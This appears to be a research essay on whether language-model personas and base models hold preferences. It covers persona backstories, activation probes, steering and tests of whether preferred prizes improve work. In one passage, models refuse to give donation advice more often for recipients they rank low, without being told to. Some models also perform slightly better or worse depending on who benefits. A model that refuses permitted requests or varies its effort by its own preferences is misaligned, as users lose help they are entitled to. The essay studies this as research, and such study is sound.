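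Backstories also don't outperform shorter descriptions as uniformly as Kang suggests. In two later Pew surveys, the base version of Mixtral came closer to the public's answers with a short biography assembled from the respondent's traits (distances of 0.359 and 0.237) than with the open-ended backstories (0.392 and 0.320 at best). All these figures compare groups, so they don't show that a persona answers like the particular respondent it stands in for.

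Longer backstories helped more on questions where group membership matters. In a second study, base models answered a series of life-history interview questions, which lengthened the average backstory from about 470 tokens to 2,500. A post-trained model checked each answer and rejected any that contradicted the backstory or went off topic. One rejected answer had turned into the credits for a hurdy-gurdy recording. Similar failures are likely when a base-model persona is asked 500 questions in one document.

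Kang tested these personas on how American partisans rate each other's morality, intelligence and similar traits. Among real people, Democrats rate Democrats 1.63 points higher on average than Republicans do. For the base model Mistral Small, the gap was 0.05 when the prompt listed the respondent's traits, including party, and 1.02 with the long interview. For Mixtral, it was 0.69 with the list and 1.26 with the interview. Given only a list of traits, Mistral Small's Republicans and Democrats rated Democrats almost the same, so a coherence score for "a Republican" would have been badly mislabelled.

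GPT-4o, a post-trained model, got closer to the human gap (1.26 for ratings of Democrats and 1.49 for ratings of Republicans) when it first analysed the backstory and then reasoned about each answer. But its personas within each party were too alike, so the gaps relative to the spread of the answers were more than 50% larger than in real people. This method differs from Kang's in several ways, so post-training may not be the only cause.

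Post-trained models also tend to announce a persona's preferences. In a travel-planning exercise, the traveller has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the base model both replied that they were doing well, while the post-trained model immediately brought up outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with about one for base models and people. A model that treats a description as a checklist might well produce a more coherent ranking than the person described would.

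### What a description leaves open

Kang notes that a real respondent has definite traits, whereas a backstory gives only a probability for each trait it doesn't mention. Kang therefore asks each persona the same demographic questions several times. For example, the story about the roses may not specify how its narrator votes, so the model's answer can change from one prompt to the next.

Suppose a backstory leaves a 70% chance that the narrator supports one party and a 30% chance of the other, and that supporters of the two parties make opposite choices on a fifth of the pairs and the same choices on the rest. Even if every possible narrator is completely decisive, decisiveness on the disputed pairs is |2 × 0.7 − 1| = 0.4, and over all pairs it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. It falls 0.12 short of 1 because the backstory doesn't settle which party the narrator supports.

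Stating the party would close this gap, but an added trait has to fit the backstory. When Kang attached respondents' traits to randomly chosen backstories, the distance for the base version of Llama 3 70B rose from 0.227 to 0.270, which is worse than giving it the traits with no backstory.

To check whether backstories specify personas well enough for their scores to be worth reporting, researchers could put the same questions to a hundred personas, then assemble scrambled "people" by taking each answer from a different persona. If the real personas' held-out accuracy is no higher than the scrambled ones', the backstories have not specified anything that matters to these choices, and the score still describes the pool of authors. The test needs outcomes that people rank differently, because both groups would score well on outcomes that nearly everyone ranks the same way.

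### Probes that follow the persona

Gilg and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from activations, and these probes show more clearly how little text it takes to change a preference. The utilities came from models' choices among 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and the models then carried out the tasks they chose. The probe uses activations from a prompt that contains only one task, without the alternative.

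On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

They then wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in a single sentence. For example, the person might be fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and find them painfully dull in the other. When the two versions were compared, the matching task ranked first out of 50 on the probe in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. One sentence can therefore be enough to shift the probe's output, at least in a post-trained model and for a task that closely matches the sentence.

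Predictions from the Assistant's probe correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, even though that persona's ranking is slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's. Steering with the same probe also raised six other personas' average rate of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%.

The probes transfer only partly between personas. For pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was reading. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same, so the network has other ways of choosing. Steering along the probe's direction moved Qwen's choices by about 6 percentage points in a small pilot, compared with 94 for Gemma.

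This internal state also encodes position. In one set of prompts, the researchers replaced Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt listing the same two tasks in the opposite order. This flipped the choice 84% of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks instead, the choice still flipped 31% of the time, so the activations there partly encode which slot to pick.

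### The pretrained version of Gemma

Every model in the paper is post-trained. An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, uses the pretrained version of Gemma-3-27B, but only for its activations. The author trained a probe on them to predict the post-trained version's utilities. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the post-trained model's own activations and 0.35 for one that used a small text encoder. The base model made no choices, so the experiment doesn't show what it prefers.

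The post offers two explanations. Pretraining may have taught the network to represent what its current character values, and every later character could then use that representation. Or the base model may represent only descriptive features of tasks that happen to correlate with the Assistant's preferences, and post-training then turns these features into evaluations.

A follow-up in the comments somewhat favours the second explanation. A much larger text encoder came close to the base model's result, so the base model's activations may mostly provide a good description of the task. The comparison with the post-trained model is also hard to interpret, because the author read the two models' activations at different tokens, and post-training may simply teach a model to gather information where the user's turn ends.

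A direct test would be to fit utilities to the base model's own choices under several backstories, then train a probe to predict the utilities under one of them. If the probe also predicts the new utilities when the narrator changes, the base model has something like the first kind of machinery.

### Shared machinery and shared preferences

Even if that test succeeds and a single direction represents how good an option is for whichever persona is active, the direction would not necessarily represent the network's own preference. A chess program can use one evaluation function for both players, reading the score from the point of view of whoever is to move. The function affects every move, but the program doesn't favour White or Black. Gilg and colleagues found something similar when they steered open-ended answers. The same direction made the evil persona more evil but left the Assistant's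 evilness at the bottom of the scale.

If the network had a preference of its own, it would have to lean towards the same outcomes whoever is speaking. Let d be the described person's log-odds of choosing x over y, and λ the network's lean towards x. The model's log-odds are then d + λ. For someone with exactly the opposite view they are −d + λ, and the average of the two is λ. The same arithmetic separates position bias from utility.

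Two people with opposite opinions may not hold them equally strongly, but answers from real people can supply the missing values. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another choose x in a survey, and a base model's personas for those groups choose it 85% and 26% of the time. The model's rates are both about 0.35 higher in log-odds than the survey's, which would be evidence of a lean toward x.

A lean in a model's answers would not yet be evidence of a value. The model could be imitating some groups worse than others, perhaps because those groups wrote less of the training text. In Kang's study of partisan ratings, for example, all five base models given long backstories matched Democrats' ratings more closely than Republicans'.

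Gilg and colleagues looked for a common lean towards the Assistant's preferences and did not find one. After accounting for the persona that supplied the training data and the persona under test, the probes' remaining errors resembled the Assistant's utilities no more than they resembled those of several other personas, and slightly less than they resembled the mathematician's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant in Gemma, but not against every other kind of lean.

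### Offering a model what it prefers

A ranking that belongs to the model should affect more than its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with a writing competition and found no such effect, even though fitted utilities predicted the same models' choices well. The prizes came from the top or bottom third of each model's own ranking, and three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prize.

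The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the win rate for preferred outcomes was nearly even, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit, but a direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced work that won 61.2% of comparisons.

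Several further checks support the null result. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in essay quality. The models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than they did for a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before writing didn't help either. The models were capable of better work, because an appeal for effort raised quality above a baseline that the preferred outcomes failed to beat. The data could still fit an effect of two or three percentage points.

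Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a much closer link when the behaviour was giving advice. They had five frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients, then asked in separate prompts which of two recipients a user should support. The models' preferences and their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

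Advice is a weak test of whether a preference motivates anything, because "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?" The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. The refusals are stronger evidence, because all five models were more likely to refuse to advise when they ranked the recipients low, and the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

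Slama and colleagues also had the models answer yes-or-no reading questions for a user who would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two of the five models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into computer systems, preferences made no detectable difference, but with only ten recipients per model, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

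The two studies suggest that a fitted ranking predicts what a post-trained model will recommend but very little about how well the model will work. Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training to be helpful may push a model to do good work whoever benefits, which would outweigh its preferences. Or the preferences may be associations learned from the training text, which can produce a ranking without motivating the model.

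### A comparable test on a base model

These explanations make different predictions for a base model. If helpfulness training masks preferences, an effect might appear in the base model, which hasn't had that training. If the preferences are only associations, the base model shouldn't show an effect either, except one that comes from the characters' motivation.

The competition would need some redesign because a base model writes as well as the imagined author would. The prompt should look like a record of a real contest, with a call for entries, a prize, a short biography of the entrant and then the entry. To check whether quality can vary at all, some entrants should be prize-winning writers and others reluctant beginners.

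The prizes should be outcomes on which two rankings disagree. One is the entrant's ranking, fitted to choices the model makes after the same biography, and the other comes from the model's answers to bare questions. If the entries are better when the entrant likes the prize, the model is portraying a motivated writer. If they are better when the entrant dislikes the prize but it ranks high on bare questions, the entrant's wishes can't be the reason.

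Base models also make judges unnecessary. Researchers can prepare a strong entry and a weak one, and read off the probability the model gives to each. For a prize o, let

D(o) = log P(strong entry | o) − log P(weak entry | o).

The effect of changing the prize from o₂ to o₁ is then D(o₁) − D(o₂). The two entries stay the same, so differences in their length or subject cancel out. One remaining confound is that documents that mention certain causes may just be better written. To measure it, the researchers could move the same words into an unrelated notice in the document, where they no longer describe a prize, and check whether the difference persists.

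One of the two researchers behind the competition study agrees that it would be interesting to test base models, but he sees no reason to expect them to be more able to act on such preferences, if they have any. One possible reason is that helpfulness training hides an effect, though nobody has shown that it does.
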